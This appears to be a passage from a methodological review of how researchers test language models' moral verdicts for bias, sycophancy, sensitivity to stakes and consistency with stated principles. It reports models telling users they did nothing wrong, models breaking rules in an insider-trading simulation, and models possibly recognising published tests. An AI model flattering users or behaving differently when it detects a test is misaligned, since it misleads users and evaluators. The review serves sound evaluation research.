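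Young and Matthews compared some of these options in their audit of emergency triage. Models rated how urgently patients needed care, from 1 (most urgent) to 5. These ratings are medical rather than moral, but they affect who is treated first. In the main test, five models rated 9,346 patients twice, once as a man and once as a woman, with the name changed to match.

They also repeated the test after removing each patient's name, age and gender, to see whether this would reduce bias. With those details gone, the two versions of a case should be identical texts, so the flips that remain give a rough noise floor:

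| Model | Flips after changing gender and name | Flips between identical texts | Main-test flips that made the woman less urgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% | 57% |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 9.9% | 4.8% | 53% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% | 68% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% | 48% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 43.8% | 63.5% | 48% |

Young and Matthews conclude that all five models were sensitive to gender beyond random variation, because every flip rate in the main test exceeded 5%. They had chosen that threshold in advance, and a check on Gemini, which changed only 0.4% of its ratings on a rerun, seemed to support it. But the identical texts suggest that 5% was far too low for DeepSeek, Mistral and Nemotron, even though all the models ran at temperature 0. (The comparison is imperfect, since removing a patient's age might make the rating harder and therefore noisier.)

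DeepSeek's results again show why the direction of flips matters. Its flip rate was no higher than its noise floor, but in every 100 pairs it rated about eight patients as less urgent when they were women and only four when they were men. When the two texts were identical, its flips split evenly between the two directions. Gemini's ratings, by contrast, clearly responded to the change of identity but leaned against women only slightly.

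GPT-4.1 Nano and Mistral showed no clear lean for or against women. The 95% confidence intervals for the share of flips that went against women were 49–56% and 45–51%, respectively, which rules out an overall imbalance as large as DeepSeek's. Nemotron's flips favoured women very slightly.

The imbalance was greatest for chest pain, where DeepSeek rated 91 patients as less urgent when described as women and 10 as less urgent when described as men. A patient's sex can be medically relevant, so these differences don't show that the women's ratings were too low. Young and Matthews say their figures measure disagreement between ratings, not harm to patients.

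To find out what caused the lean, they tested DeepSeek and Gemini with smaller changes. One test changed the gender word and pronouns but kept the name. Another changed the name to one from the same gender and racial group, such as Keisha to Aaliyah. The second test controls for changing a name at all, but it can't show whether a man's name has a different effect from a woman's.

| Change to DeepSeek's cases | Flip rate | Flips that made the woman less urgent |
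|---|---|---|
| Name only, same gender | 9.9% | 50% |
| Gender word and pronouns only | 11.0% | 61% |
| Both, with a name of the other gender | 12.0% | 68% |

The flip rates are nearly the same, but changing the gender word shifted verdicts in a consistent direction, while replacing a name with another of the same gender did not. The shift was stronger when the name matched the new gender, perhaps because "Keisha, 59-year-old male" signals a man less clearly than "DeShawn, 59-year-old male".

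Young and Matthews report that neither smaller change biased Gemini's ratings against women, and they suggest that the bias comes from the combination of name and gender. This conclusion is less secure because they ran the smaller changes through a different online service from the main test, and they seem to have compared the results with original ratings from the main test's service. Changing Keisha to Aaliyah flipped 18.5% of Gemini's ratings, more than changing both gender and name did, but some of these flips may reflect a difference between the services.

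Instructions to ignore the patient's demographics had mixed effects. They reduced the share of Gemini's flips that went against women from 57% to 52%, but left DeepSeek's at 68%. Mistral and GPT-4.1 Nano changed their ratings about three times as often as before. It is unclear how many of those changes were responses to gender, because there was no noise floor for the new instructions.

### Race, nationality and religion

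Results about gender don't show how a model responds to other features. Young and Matthews found that DeepSeek's lean against women was strongest among Hispanic patients and weakest among Black patients, but they kept each patient's race the same in both versions, so their results don't show whether changing it would change the rating.

Salinas, Haim and Nyarko found in an audit that models gave less favourable advice when a name suggested a woman or a member of a racial minority, and the least favourable when it suggested a Black woman. This makes it plausible that names also affect moral verdicts, but a model could give biased advice and still judge conduct evenly.

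In the visa-application pilot described earlier, GPT-5.2 usually put a Christian group ahead of an Islamic one. The pilot made the model choose between the two groups, as a Moral Machine prompt does. A swap test would instead describe one applicant's conduct, change only the applicant's religion, and ask in each version whether the conduct was wrong.

The experiments with Chip and Tyrone suggest two precautions for such tests. One is to use several names for each group, matched for apparent class, so that a single unusual name is less likely to produce the result. The other is to look for effects that cancel out. If a model favours one political party in stories about taxes and the other in stories about policing, its average lean could be zero.

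### The same conflict told by each side

A tester can also keep the people the same and change who is asking. In *Social Sycophancy*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) introduced ELEPHANT, a set of tests for whether models protect a user's self-image too much. They gave eight models 2,000 forum posts in which the top comment blamed the narrator. On average, the models told 42% of these narrators that they had done nothing wrong, and the rate ranged from 18% to 65% across models. In one example, GPT-4o cleared someone who had left bags of rubbish on a tree branch because a park had no bins.

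This test needs the forum's verdict as an answer key. It also can't distinguish a model that sides with its users from one that is lenient towards everybody.

ELEPHANT's paired test has each side tell the story, so it needs no answer key. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) describes a model as showing "moral sycophancy" if it tells both narrators that they are not at fault. *FIGS* (2026), which proposes another way to measure sycophancy, notes that the paired test more directly targets whether a model's support depends on who is asking than ELEPHANT's scores for single replies do.

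*Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* argues that favouring both users requires inconsistent moral judgments. That depends on what "not at fault" means. Suppose Dan shouted at his flatmate Sam for eating his food, and each of them asks a model whether he was at fault:

| Verdict when Dan asks | Verdict when Sam asks | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|
| Only Sam is at fault | Only Dan is at fault | No |
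| Only Dan is at fault | Only Sam is at fault | No |
| No one is at fault | No one is at fault | Yes |
| Both are at fault | Both are at fault | Yes |

If the only labels are "at fault" and "not at fault", the first and third rows look the same because the model clears the narrator each time, so the tester needs all four labels. The second row is also worth counting, because a model that always blames the person asking is as inconsistent as one that always blames the other person, even though it isn't flattering anyone.

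The two narrators may also leave out different facts, so a fair judge who heard each account separately could believe both. The fix suggested for third-person retellings also works here, which is to have both accounts give the same facts and say that the flatmates agree on them.

Even then, a lenient model will often clear both narrators. If it clears 80% of the people on each side, it must clear both in at least 60% of conflicts, whether or not it favors the user. The tester can check for this by telling the story in the third person and asking about Dan and Sam separately. If a model clears both people in 65% of conflicts when each of them is the user, but in only 25% when neither is, leniency can explain the 25%. The other 40 percentage points are evidence that the model favors the user.

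## Do verdicts track rising stakes in one direction?

When only the stakes of a case rise, current models rarely switch their verdicts back and forth. But this is weak evidence of good judgment, because a model that ignores the stakes wouldn't switch either. In the main study so far, rewording a case without changing the stakes moved one model's verdict rate by 99 percentage points.

### When more harm should mean no less blame

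Suppose a factory manager ignores a leaking valve, and the leak kills 10 fish in a pond. The follow-up cases raise the number to 100, 1,000 and 10,000. Under the directional relation, a model may start to condemn him at any point on this scale, but it shouldn't condemn him for 100 fish and excuse him for 1,000.

This holds no matter how much someone cares about fish. Each larger harm includes the smaller one, and nothing in the manager's favour has changed. So anyone who thinks 100 dead fish are enough to make his conduct wrong has no reason to think 1,000 are not.

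The argument fails if raising the stakes also adds a reason on the other side. If closing the valve on the largest leak would endanger a worker, the manager has a new reason to leave it alone, and a verdict of "not wrong" could be reasonable again. Tennant and colleagues make the general point that moral reasoning is defeasible, meaning that new facts can overturn a conclusion that was sound without them.

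### Three dilemmas at five levels

Libert and colleagues tested the relation on nine models, each acting as a software agent in three dilemmas. One is the chemical leak described earlier. In another, a technical-support agent is told to flag customers whose plan doesn't suit their needs. It is dealing with a confused elderly customer who has already turned down an upgrade as too expensive. In the third, a prospective customer asks a financial company's agent about the company's data policy. The agent is supposed to be helpful, but also to link to the policy instead of explaining it.

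| Dilemma | Action recorded | What rises over the five levels |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical leak | Entering the code to intervene | Harm, from a contained breach to a poisoned wildlife reserve and school |
| Upgrade | Recommending the upgrade | Extra cost, from a trivial fee to half the customer's monthly pension |
| Data policy | Giving the detail directly | Sensitivity of the data, from name and email to financial and medical records |

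The researchers ran each level of each ambiguous dilemma in five wordings, 100 times per wording, alongside the versions with a settled answer.

Some scales come closer than others to varying a single dimension. The leak eventually reaches a school, which adds children, but this only strengthens the case for intervening. The data scale is less clear, because more sensitive data gives the customer a stronger claim to a direct answer but may also give the company more reason to refer people to the exact text of its policy.

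### How the scores work

The *stability* score, S, measures how much the verdict rate depends on the wording. At each level *j*, the researchers calculate the variance $s_j^2$ of the five wordings' verdict rates, subtract the variance that sampling noise would produce, and divide by 0.30, the largest variance that five rates can have:

$$S = 1-\sqrt{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5}\frac{\max\left(0,\; s_j^2-\bar p_j(1-\bar p_j)/100\right)}{0.30}}$$

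Here $\bar p_j$ is the average rate at that level. If the five wordings give rates of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 at every level, the variance is 0.025, of which noise accounts for 0.0024, and S is 0.73. S can therefore be fairly good even when the rates for two wordings differ by 40 percentage points.

The *monotonicity* score, M, uses only the average rate at each level. It compares the net movement N, from the lowest level to the highest, with the total movement T, which adds up every step in either direction:

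$$N = |\bar p_5-\bar p_1|, \qquad T=\sum_{j=1}^{4}|\bar p_{j+1}-\bar p_j|$$

Suppose the rates are 0.2, 0.5, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.9. The net movement N is 0.7. The step sizes are 0.3, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1, so the total movement T is 1.1, and the ratio N/T is 0.64. If the rates had never fallen, N and T would be equal and the ratio would be 1.

Sampling noise creates small reversals even when the true rates are all the same. The researchers estimate how much movement this noise adds to T and subtract it. With 500 runs per level, the estimate in this example is 0.07, and subtracting it raises M to 0.7/1.03, or 0.68. If the reversals are no larger than the noise estimate, the researchers set M to 1.

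That last rule makes M erratic for models that don't respond to the stakes. Rates of 0.50, 0.52, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.50 backtrack by less than the noise estimate of about 0.08, so M is 1. Rates of 0.50, 0.52, 0.50, 0.53 and 0.50 backtrack by slightly more than the estimate, and since the net movement is zero, M is 0. A model with a true rate of 0.5 at every level and in every wording would backtrack by more than the estimate nearly half the time, so a low M can't be interpreted without checking the underlying rates.

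### What the nine models did

M was below 0.9 in only five of the 27 combinations of model and dilemma. None of the five involved the chemical leak, where every model either intervened more often as the harm grew or was already intervening almost every time.

Models' verdicts shifted most with the stakes in the upgrade dilemma. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the upgrade in 96% of runs at the lowest price and 2% at the highest. Most other models also recommended it less often as the price rose, but Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large barely changed. GPT-5.4 recommended it less often with each increase up to the fourth price, then more often at the fifth, which would take half the customer's pension.

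Most models' answers about the data policy hardly depended on how sensitive the data was. Six of the nine had verdict rates close enough to 50% to score below 0.20 for decisiveness. Llama's rates moved in the opposite direction from the other models', as it chose disclosure more often for the least sensitive data. But its M was only 0.57, and Libert and colleagues suspect that the pattern reflects instability rather than a principle.

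Wording had a much less orderly effect. The last column below gives the largest difference between any two wordings at the same level of the same dilemma. The other columns give each model's overall score, which is the geometric mean of stability, monotonicity, decisiveness and performance on the versions with a settled answer.

| Model | Chemical leak | Upgrade | Data policy | Largest gap between wordings |
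|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 88 points |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.35 | 55 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 99 points |
| Llama 3.3 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.36 | 73 points |
| Mistral Large | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.23 | 46 points |
| GLM 5.1 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.45 | 86 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.21 | 77 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.19 | 75 points |
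| GPT-5.4 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.41 | 97 points |

Each gap is the largest of 15, so it doesn't describe a model's typical behaviour. Sampling noise can't explain gaps this large, because with 100 runs per version it would rarely make five equivalent wordings differ by more than about 20 points at a given level. A faulty rewording could explain some of the gaps, and the paper doesn't report an independent check of the wordings.

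The insider-trading simulation gave similar results. Libert and colleagues changed details such as company names, tool names and sentence structure. Llama 3.3 broke the rules in anywhere from 0% of runs with some company names to 88.7% in other versions. Three other models, including GPT-5, never broke the rules in any reworded version. They may be firmly disposed against insider trading, or they may have recognised a published test. The possibility of recognition is partly why the researchers wrote new dilemmas.

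### Passing without noticing the stakes

M is the same for a rise as for a fall, and a model whose verdicts don't change with the stakes gets the top score. Here are five invented sets of verdict rates for the factory manager case, each covering five levels of harm. Decisiveness is 1 when every rate is 0 or 1, and 0 when every rate is 0.5.

| Pattern | Rate of "wrong" as the harm grows | M | Decisiveness | Satisfies the relation? |
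|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual rise | 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 | 1 | 0.32 | Yes |
| One threshold | 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| No response | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Steady fall | 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 | 1 | 0.32 | No |
| Back and forth | 0.2, 0.5, 0.3, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.68 | 0.30 | No |

The model with a steady fall gets a perfect M even though it becomes less likely to condemn the manager as he kills more fish. Libert and colleagues allowed movement in either direction because they recorded whichever action was easiest to detect, and rising stakes could make that action more or less appropriate. When the right direction is known, a tester should count only movement in the wrong direction, which is 0.8 for the steady fall and 0.2 for the model that goes back and forth.

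The table also shows that the overall score can favour rigid models. A model loses marks for decisiveness if its rate rises gradually, but not if it always gives the same answer. In the chemical leak case, several of the smaller models intervened regardless of the stakes and still scored very highly. The researchers consider this legitimate because both choices are defensible, but they acknowledge that training a model to raise its score could encourage rigid rule-following.

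Half of the versions with a settled answer favour the recorded action and half oppose it. A model that never changed its answer would therefore get half of them right, which counts as zero and makes its overall score zero. A model could still get full marks by ignoring the stakes and changing its answer only when everyone involved agreed. In the data-policy dilemma, Claude sometimes failed to change its answer even then. It insisted on giving details after the legal team had said that the internal documents contained errors and the customer had asked to read the policy online.

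Another complication in the upgrade dilemma is that the better choice changes as the price rises. A cheap upgrade may help the customer, but one that costs half a pension will probably do harm. Every price rise still weakens the case for recommending the upgrade, so the directional relation holds. But the change undermines the assumption that either choice is defensible at every price. A model that always recommends the upgrade is probably wrong at the highest prices, and M can't detect that mistake.

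Three dilemmas are also too few to support general claims about a model. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.99 on the chemical leak and 0.21 on the data policy, so different dilemmas could easily have changed the averages.

### Earlier checks with a known direction

In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023), Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr tested models using relations whose direction was known. For example, they asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 to predict the men's 100-metre world record in five future years. Nobody knows the right answers, but the record time can't increase.

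They scored each set of forecasts by its rank correlation with the years, which is 1 if the forecasts are in the right order and −1 if they are in reverse. They counted a correlation below 0.6 as a strong violation, which GPT-3.5-turbo had on 42% of 50 such questions and GPT-4 on 16%. This score reflects the direction of changes but not the size of a reversal. In the back-and-forth example, only two neighbouring rates are out of order, so their correlation with the level of harm is 0.9, which would count as only a mild violation.

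The researchers also gave GPT-3.5-turbo the criminal records of 1,560 suspects and asked whether each should get bail. They then made the records better or worse, for example by changing the number of previous crimes. For 78 suspects (5%), the model refused bail but granted it with a worse record. A bail decision is closer to a moral verdict than a sports forecast is, and it is hard to dispute that a worse record should not help a suspect get bail. But each suspect had ten altered records, so the share of comparisons showing this error may have been lower than 5%.

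### How people respond to numbers

People often respond weakly to the size of a harm, a tendency known as *scope insensitivity*. Dickert et al. (2015), in *Scope insensitivity*, describe *psychophysical numbing*, in which each additional life saved counts for less than the one before. They also suggest that people give more weight to the proportion of victims saved than to the number.

Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues found that people thought saving a fixed number of lives was more beneficial when fewer lives were at risk in total. Västfjäll and colleagues found that people's compassion declined as the number of endangered children rose from one to two to eight. Raiyan (2026) recounts both experiments in *Narrative over Numbers*.

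These are different failures. If saving 100 people seems only slightly better than saving 10, the response is weak but goes in the right direction, so it satisfies the relation. If eight children in danger move people less than one child does, the response goes in the wrong direction. (Feeling less compassion isn't the same as judging that eight deaths matter less, though it may influence that judgment.)

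A weak response isn't always a mistake either, because the directional relation doesn't specify how much a verdict should change. Someone can think that murdering ten people is wrong without thinking it is exactly ten times as wrong as murdering one. It is harder to justify valuing the hundredth life saved less than the first.

### Do models respond to the number of victims?

Several studies from 2026 suggest that models also respond weakly to the size of the stakes, though most of the studies measure donations, preferences or feelings instead of moral verdicts.

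Raiyan tested 16 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, in 51,955 trials. The models read about people in need and decided how many whole dollars of a $5 budget to donate. He reports psychophysical numbing and also "perfect quantity neglect", meaning that the number of victims made no difference. The small budget may partly explain this, because a model that gives $5 to one victim can't give more to a hundred.

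In the same study, models tended to give more to one described person than to a group presented as statistics. The average difference was 0.22 standard deviations. It reached 1.56 in some models trained to follow instructions, but models specialised for reasoning tended to give more to the group. The two appeals differ in vividness as well as number, so the result doesn't show that a larger number of people in itself reduces giving.

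*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) gives an example of a model whose preference for saving humans rises only slightly as the number saved increases. It reports estimated utilities, which are scores for how strongly a model prefers each outcome. Qwen3.5 9B's scores were −2.16 for saving one cockroach, 2.27 for saving two humans and 2.91 for saving 60 humans. Going from one cockroach to two humans raised the score about seven times as much as going from two humans to 60.

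The way a tester asks for ratings can also make them rise less with the stakes. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, had nine chat models rate how it would feel to win or lose between £0.20 and £12. When the models rated each amount in a separate prompt, the ratings were roughly proportional to the amount raised to a power between 0.01 and 0.37, so multiplying the amount by ten raised the rating by between 2% and 134%. But two of the models gave nearly proportional ratings when they saw all the amounts together. These models could tell the amounts apart, but may have lacked a fixed reference point for a middling rating. Ratings of moral wrongness could have the same problem.

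A moral principle may also justify a verdict that doesn't change with the numbers. In *CORDA* (2026), nine of ten models behaved most like someone who puts avoiding direct harm above minimising total harm. For example, they would let five patients die rather than kill one healthy patient. If a model applies the rule that killing an innocent person is always wrong, its verdict shouldn't change when the number saved rises from five to 50. To test whether numbers affect a model's verdicts, a tester should choose a case in which no such rule applies, such as a choice between two rescues.

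Some models instead respond too strongly. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a case about banning a controversial user from a social media platform. Adding serious consequences shifted people's preferences moderately but completely reversed those of some models. Models in the GPT-4 and Claude series also reversed their choice when the case mentioned "sleepless nights and anxiety". A single reversal would satisfy the directional relation, so only a comparison with people suggests that it is excessive.

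Tests can also vary how much a model must give up to avoid a harm. *HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) had models drive simulated tractors and decide whether to run over an animal or use extra fuel to go around it. Four of six models responded to changes in the amount of fuel required. But adding four lines about how the tractor worked raised the share of animals killed from 3% to 18% for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 4% to 39% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Irrelevant text of the same length made no difference.

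A more direct test of moral verdicts would vary the number of victims, say from 1 to 10, 100 and 1,000, while keeping the act and the description of the victims fixed. The tester would use several wordings for each number, to compare the effects of number and wording, and would ask for a rating as well as a verdict.

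## Do models follow the principles they state?

A language model may say that people should keep their promises and then excuse someone who breaks one. It may be ignoring its own principle, or it may have left out an exception when it stated the principle. Two studies from 2026 report that models condemn others for reasoning the way the models themselves do, or that they contradict themselves. Neither study had models state a principle first, and much of the inconsistency they report has an explanation other than models ignoring their principles.

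### From principle to verdict

A principle-then-case test has five steps:

1. Ask the model for a principle on some topic, including what it covers and all its exceptions.
2. Write cases that the principle covers, including some that fall under the exceptions.
3. In a fresh context, show the model the principle and one case. Ask whether the principle covers the case and whether an exception applies.
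4. In another fresh context, show the model the case without the principle and ask for a verdict.
5. Compare the verdict with what the principle requires, and classify each mismatch.

When a model's answer doesn't match the principle it stated, the mismatch may be a violation, an exception the model declared in advance, an exception it invented afterwards, or a dispute over whether the principle covers the case. Only a violation clearly counts against the model.

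The third and fourth steps need separate contexts because a model that has just applied a principle to a case could repeat the result as its verdict. Both steps also need repeated runs because sampling noise alone would otherwise produce some mismatches.

The principle a model states may also vary between runs. If the exceptions differ each time, the tester can pick one version of the principle and ask in fresh contexts whether the model accepts it. If the answer is often no, the model has no settled principle to test.

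### A worked example

Suppose a model states this principle:

> People should keep their promises, even when doing so costs them money or spoils their plans. A promise does not bind someone if the other person releases them from it, if keeping it would seriously harm anyone, or if they made it because of a lie or a threat.

The tester then writes five cases about a man called Tom and gets these invented results:

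| Case | Does the principle cover it? | Principle requires | Model's verdict | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tom promised to help a neighbour paint her fence, but went to the cinema | Yes | Wrong | Wrong | Match |
| Tom promised to drive a colleague to the airport, but took his badly injured daughter to hospital | Yes, but an exception applies | Not wrong | Not wrong | Exception declared in advance |
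| Tom promised to sell a friend his bike for £100, but sold it to a stranger for £300 | Yes | Wrong | Not wrong | Violation |
| Tom promised to cook a friend dinner, but cancelled because she had insulted his sister | Yes | Wrong | Not wrong | Exception invented afterwards |
| Tom told a friend "I should be able to make it" to a party, but stayed at home | Yes in half the runs | Unclear | Not wrong | Dispute over coverage |

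The airport verdict conflicts with the bare rule that people should keep their promises, but not with the full principle. The bike verdict violates the full principle, which specifically rules out losing money as an excuse.

The dinner case is harder to classify. When the tester asks for an explanation, the model says that people who insult your family can't expect favours from you. That may be a sensible exception that the model forgot to mention, or an excuse it made up to fit the verdict. (A model's account of its own verdict can be wrong, as when it denies that a cue moved it.)

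The tester can check whether the model's stated principle was merely incomplete by adding the exception for insults and writing 20 new pairs of cases. In each pair, someone breaks a promise to a friend, and the only difference is whether the friend has insulted their family. If the model excuses 18 of the people whose families were insulted and only 3 of the others, it is following the revised principle. If it excuses 9 and 8, the insult doesn't explain its verdicts.

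On Hare's account, a principle can have many exceptions and still be universal, so adding an exception is not a fault in itself. But a model that adds an exception after every mismatch will end up with a list of its own verdicts instead of a principle. The tester should therefore limit the number of revisions and score the model only on cases written after the last revision.

### Principles that hold other things being equal

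Most moral principles hold only when other things are equal. "People should keep their promises" usually means that a promise is a strong reason to act, which a stronger reason can outweigh. The philosopher W. D. Ross called duties of this kind *prima facie* duties. Nobody can list every reason that might outweigh a promise, so a model's verdict that doesn't fit its stated principle may still be a legitimate exception.

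A tester who reads a model's stated principle strictly would count sensible exceptions as violations. But if the tester lets any competing reason justify an exception, no verdict could show that the model had broken its principle.

One solution is to use cases in which nothing important competes with the promise, such as the cinema case. These are easy to score, but they don't test how the model weighs a promise against a serious reason to break it.

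Another solution is to turn the principle into a directional relation between two versions of a case. If a promise is a reason to help the neighbour, adding the promise can't make it more acceptable for Tom to go to the cinema. The tester can write one version in which Tom promised to help and another in which the neighbour asked but Tom never replied. Adding the promise should not change the model's verdict from "wrong" to "not wrong", however much weight the model gives to promises, so the tester doesn't need a complete list of exceptions. The tester still has to check each pair, because some promises, such as a promise to help with a burglary, may give no reason at all.

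In 2022, Jin, Levine and colleagues introduced MoralExceptQA, an earlier set of questions that tests whether models recognise when people think it is acceptable to break a rule. According to Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, it showed that models failed to capture how flexibly people respond to context. A model that applied every rule rigidly would do badly on these questions but could pass a principle-then-case test. The two tests therefore detect opposite faults, but MoralExceptQA needs human judgements as an answer key.

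### Abstract values and concrete cases

In 2024, Nunes and colleagues compared models' abstract values with their judgements of short concrete cases. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites their work as evidence of "moral hypocrisy", a gap between a model's abstract principles and its concrete judgements.

A gap of this kind is weaker evidence than a violation in a principle-then-case test, because a value doesn't require any particular verdict. A model may rate loyalty as fairly unimportant and still judge it wrong to betray a friend, perhaps because the betrayal also hurts the friend. The two answers would contradict each other only if the first were more specific, such as a claim that disloyalty is never wrong.

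The values a model states may also be unstable. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of psychological tests of models, describes Simmons's finding that models adjust their moral justifications to the political identity suggested by the prompt. The review also reports that models' scores for principled reasoning on the Defining Issues Test fall substantially when the language or the prompt changes. This suggests that models may partly be imitating the form of principled reasoning. Testers should therefore ask for a principle in several wordings and without political cues.

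### Condemning someone for the same inference

A model can also reveal a principle through its own reasoning. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, Vitali and Banaji (2026) tested whether GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet would use base rates and then condemn someone else for doing so. A base rate is how common something is in a group, such as the share of pilots who are men. The researchers adapted an experiment that Cao and colleagues ran on people in 2019.

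Each model was tested in 840 separate conversations. The model was told that a man and a woman worked for the same airline, one as a pilot and the other as a flight attendant. It estimated the chance that the man was the pilot, then was told that one of the two had spoken to air traffic control and estimated that chance again.

After some unrelated trivia questions, the model read that another man and woman had each performed surgery. It then judged whether the man was more likely, equally likely or less likely than the woman to be a doctor. Finally, it rated "Person X", who had said that the man was more likely to be a doctor, or that the woman was less likely. It rated intelligence, accuracy, fairness and justness from 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral.

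| Average result | People | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial chance that the man is the pilot | 77% | 87% | 93% |
| Chance that the man is the pilot after he speaks to air traffic control | 90% | 98% | 99% |
| Chance that the woman is the pilot after she does | 68% | 92% | 95% |
| Share answering "equally likely" about the doctors | 79% | 100% | 100% |
| Rating of Person X | 3.29 | 2.15 | 1.01 |

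Vitali and Banaji conclude that the models are more hypocritical than people, because the models used base rates about pilots and then harshly condemned Person X for using them about doctors.

But the models chose "equally likely" every time, never that the man was more likely to be a doctor, so their low ratings of Person X fit the answer they had just given. The charge of hypocrisy depends on treating the two puzzles as equivalent, but only one of the two airline workers can be the pilot, while both people who performed surgery may be doctors.

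The models' own estimates even suggest that Person X was wrong. In an earlier experiment with separate sessions, Vitali and Banaji asked what percentage of nurses perform surgery. Claude answered 0% in all 420 sessions and GPT-4o did so in 99% of them, compared with 35% of people. Bayes' rule, which gives the correct way to update a probability, shows why this matters. Let *b* be the base rate of doctors among male or female staff, and let $s_d$ and $s_n$ be the shares of doctors and nurses who perform surgery. For someone who has performed surgery,

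$$P(\text{doctor}) = \frac{b\,s_d}{b\,s_d+(1-b)\,s_n}$$

Suppose 70% of the men and 30% of the women are doctors, the rest are nurses, and half of the doctors and 5% of the nurses perform surgery. The chance of being a doctor is then 96% for the man and 81% for the woman, so Person X is right. If no nurses perform surgery, the chance is 100% for both, whatever the base rates, and Person X is wrong. The models may not have relied on this estimate when they rated Person X, but it gives them a defence that most people in the earlier experiment lacked.

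This defence doesn't apply to the other jobs the researchers tested. In one pilot study, Person X said that a man who had carved a pig was more likely to be a butcher than a woman who had done the same. Other versions involved firefighters putting out a fire and construction workers pouring concrete. People without these jobs sometimes do these things, so base rates are relevant, and Person X was probably right. Both models still rated Person X well below the midpoint for all three jobs, whereas people did not significantly condemn the statement about construction workers. But the models hadn't made their own estimates about these jobs, so the study doesn't show them rating Person X poorly for an inference they had just made themselves.

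The airline answers contain a clearer inconsistency, though it concerns probability rather than morality. In every session in which the woman had spoken to air traffic control, GPT-4o estimated that no flight attendants do this. By that estimate, the woman had to be the pilot, but GPT-4o put the chance at only 92% on average.

### Is saying it worse than thinking it?

Even if Person X had been right, the models might have had a reason to judge X differently from themselves. Saying a guess about someone's job aloud may insult them or reinforce a stereotype, even if making the guess is harmless. The models gave their estimates because the researchers had asked for numbers. Their ratings of Person X could reflect a principle such as "Don't make unnecessary remarks about people's gender", which allows using base rates to answer a question.

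Vitali and Banaji discuss a related objection, that the models may have inferred that Person X was prejudiced. They reply that the same model, in the same session, had just judged that a man was more likely to hold a job. This weakens the objection but doesn't answer it. Person X could have reached the same conclusion from statistics but may have reached it some other way, and the reply doesn't address the difference between thinking something and saying it.

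But this difference can justify low ratings only for fairness and justness. A remark can be insulting and still be accurate, yet Claude gave Person X the lowest possible rating for accuracy in 99.6% of sessions. GPT-4o's average rating for accuracy was 2.22, almost as low as its rating for fairness (2.01). Claude and GPT-4o may have treated the claim as false, or their moral disapproval may have affected all four ratings.

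In a better test, Person X would answer the same question as the model and give the same number. X would write the answer on a private form in one version and say it to the man and woman concerned in another. If the model condemned only the spoken answer, the objection would probably be to saying such things aloud. If it also condemned the private answer, the charge of hypocrisy would be much stronger.

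The low ratings also didn't always affect how the models treated Person X. In another pilot study, the models had an imaginary 30 cents and decided how much to give X. Claude gave nothing when X had said the man was more likely to be a doctor, and 15 cents when X had said the two were equally likely. GPT-4o gave about 15 cents in both cases.

### Turning answers into logic

Nokhiz and colleagues tested whether a model contradicted itself when answering prompts that suggested the same moral theory. They tested three small or mid-sized open models (Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B) on four scenarios. For each scenario, they wrote three prompts in the style of each of three theories, without naming the theory. The theories were utilitarianism, deontology (which judges acts by rules and duties) and virtue ethics (which judges acts by the character they express).

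This produced 36 prompts and 108 responses. Software agents based on Google's Gemini models worked with human annotators to translate the responses into modal logic, which has symbols for what is necessary, possible, obligatory, permitted or forbidden. The researchers then compared the three responses in each set.

The headline figure of 78% comes from one scenario under one theory, where they found a contradiction in seven of nine pairs. Across the whole study, the rate was much lower:

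| Theory suggested by the prompts | Contradictory pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Deontology | 9 of 36 | 25% |
| Utilitarianism | 7 of 36 | 19% |
| Virtue ethics | 3 of 36 | 8% |
| All three | 19 of 108 | 18% |

These counts come from the published results for each scenario. The paper gives higher averages, 22% for utilitarianism and about 14% for virtue ethics, which don't match those results. Because each prompt got only one response, there is no measure of random variation to compare the rates with.

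Many of the prompts that Nokhiz and colleagues describe as morally equivalent are not. In the scenario behind the 78% figure, a woman with late-stage dementia keeps asking for her husband, who died five years ago. Her child tells her that he is at the grocery store. One prompt describes this lie as violating a duty to tell the truth and ends with the question "Is this morally correct?" Another describes telling her the truth as putting a rigid rule above protecting her and ends with the same question. The question is about lying in the first prompt and about telling the truth in the second, so a model could answer "yes" to one and "no" to the other without contradicting itself.

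Other prompts add different facts. In a scenario about library funding, one utilitarian prompt says the benefits of funding small rural branches outweigh the added convenience for people in the city. Another says spreading the money evenly would reduce total library use. A utilitarian should consider both claims, and they support different recommendations. A model that changed its recommendation might therefore be applying utilitarianism correctly.

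The translation into logic creates further problems. GPT-OSS's three answers about the dementia scenario all lean towards allowing the lie, but two of the three pairs count as contradictory. In one answer, a strict Kantian would forbid any lie, while in another, Kantian ethics can allow one when a person can no longer understand the truth. These statements conflict about Kantian ethics, but not about what the woman's child should do.

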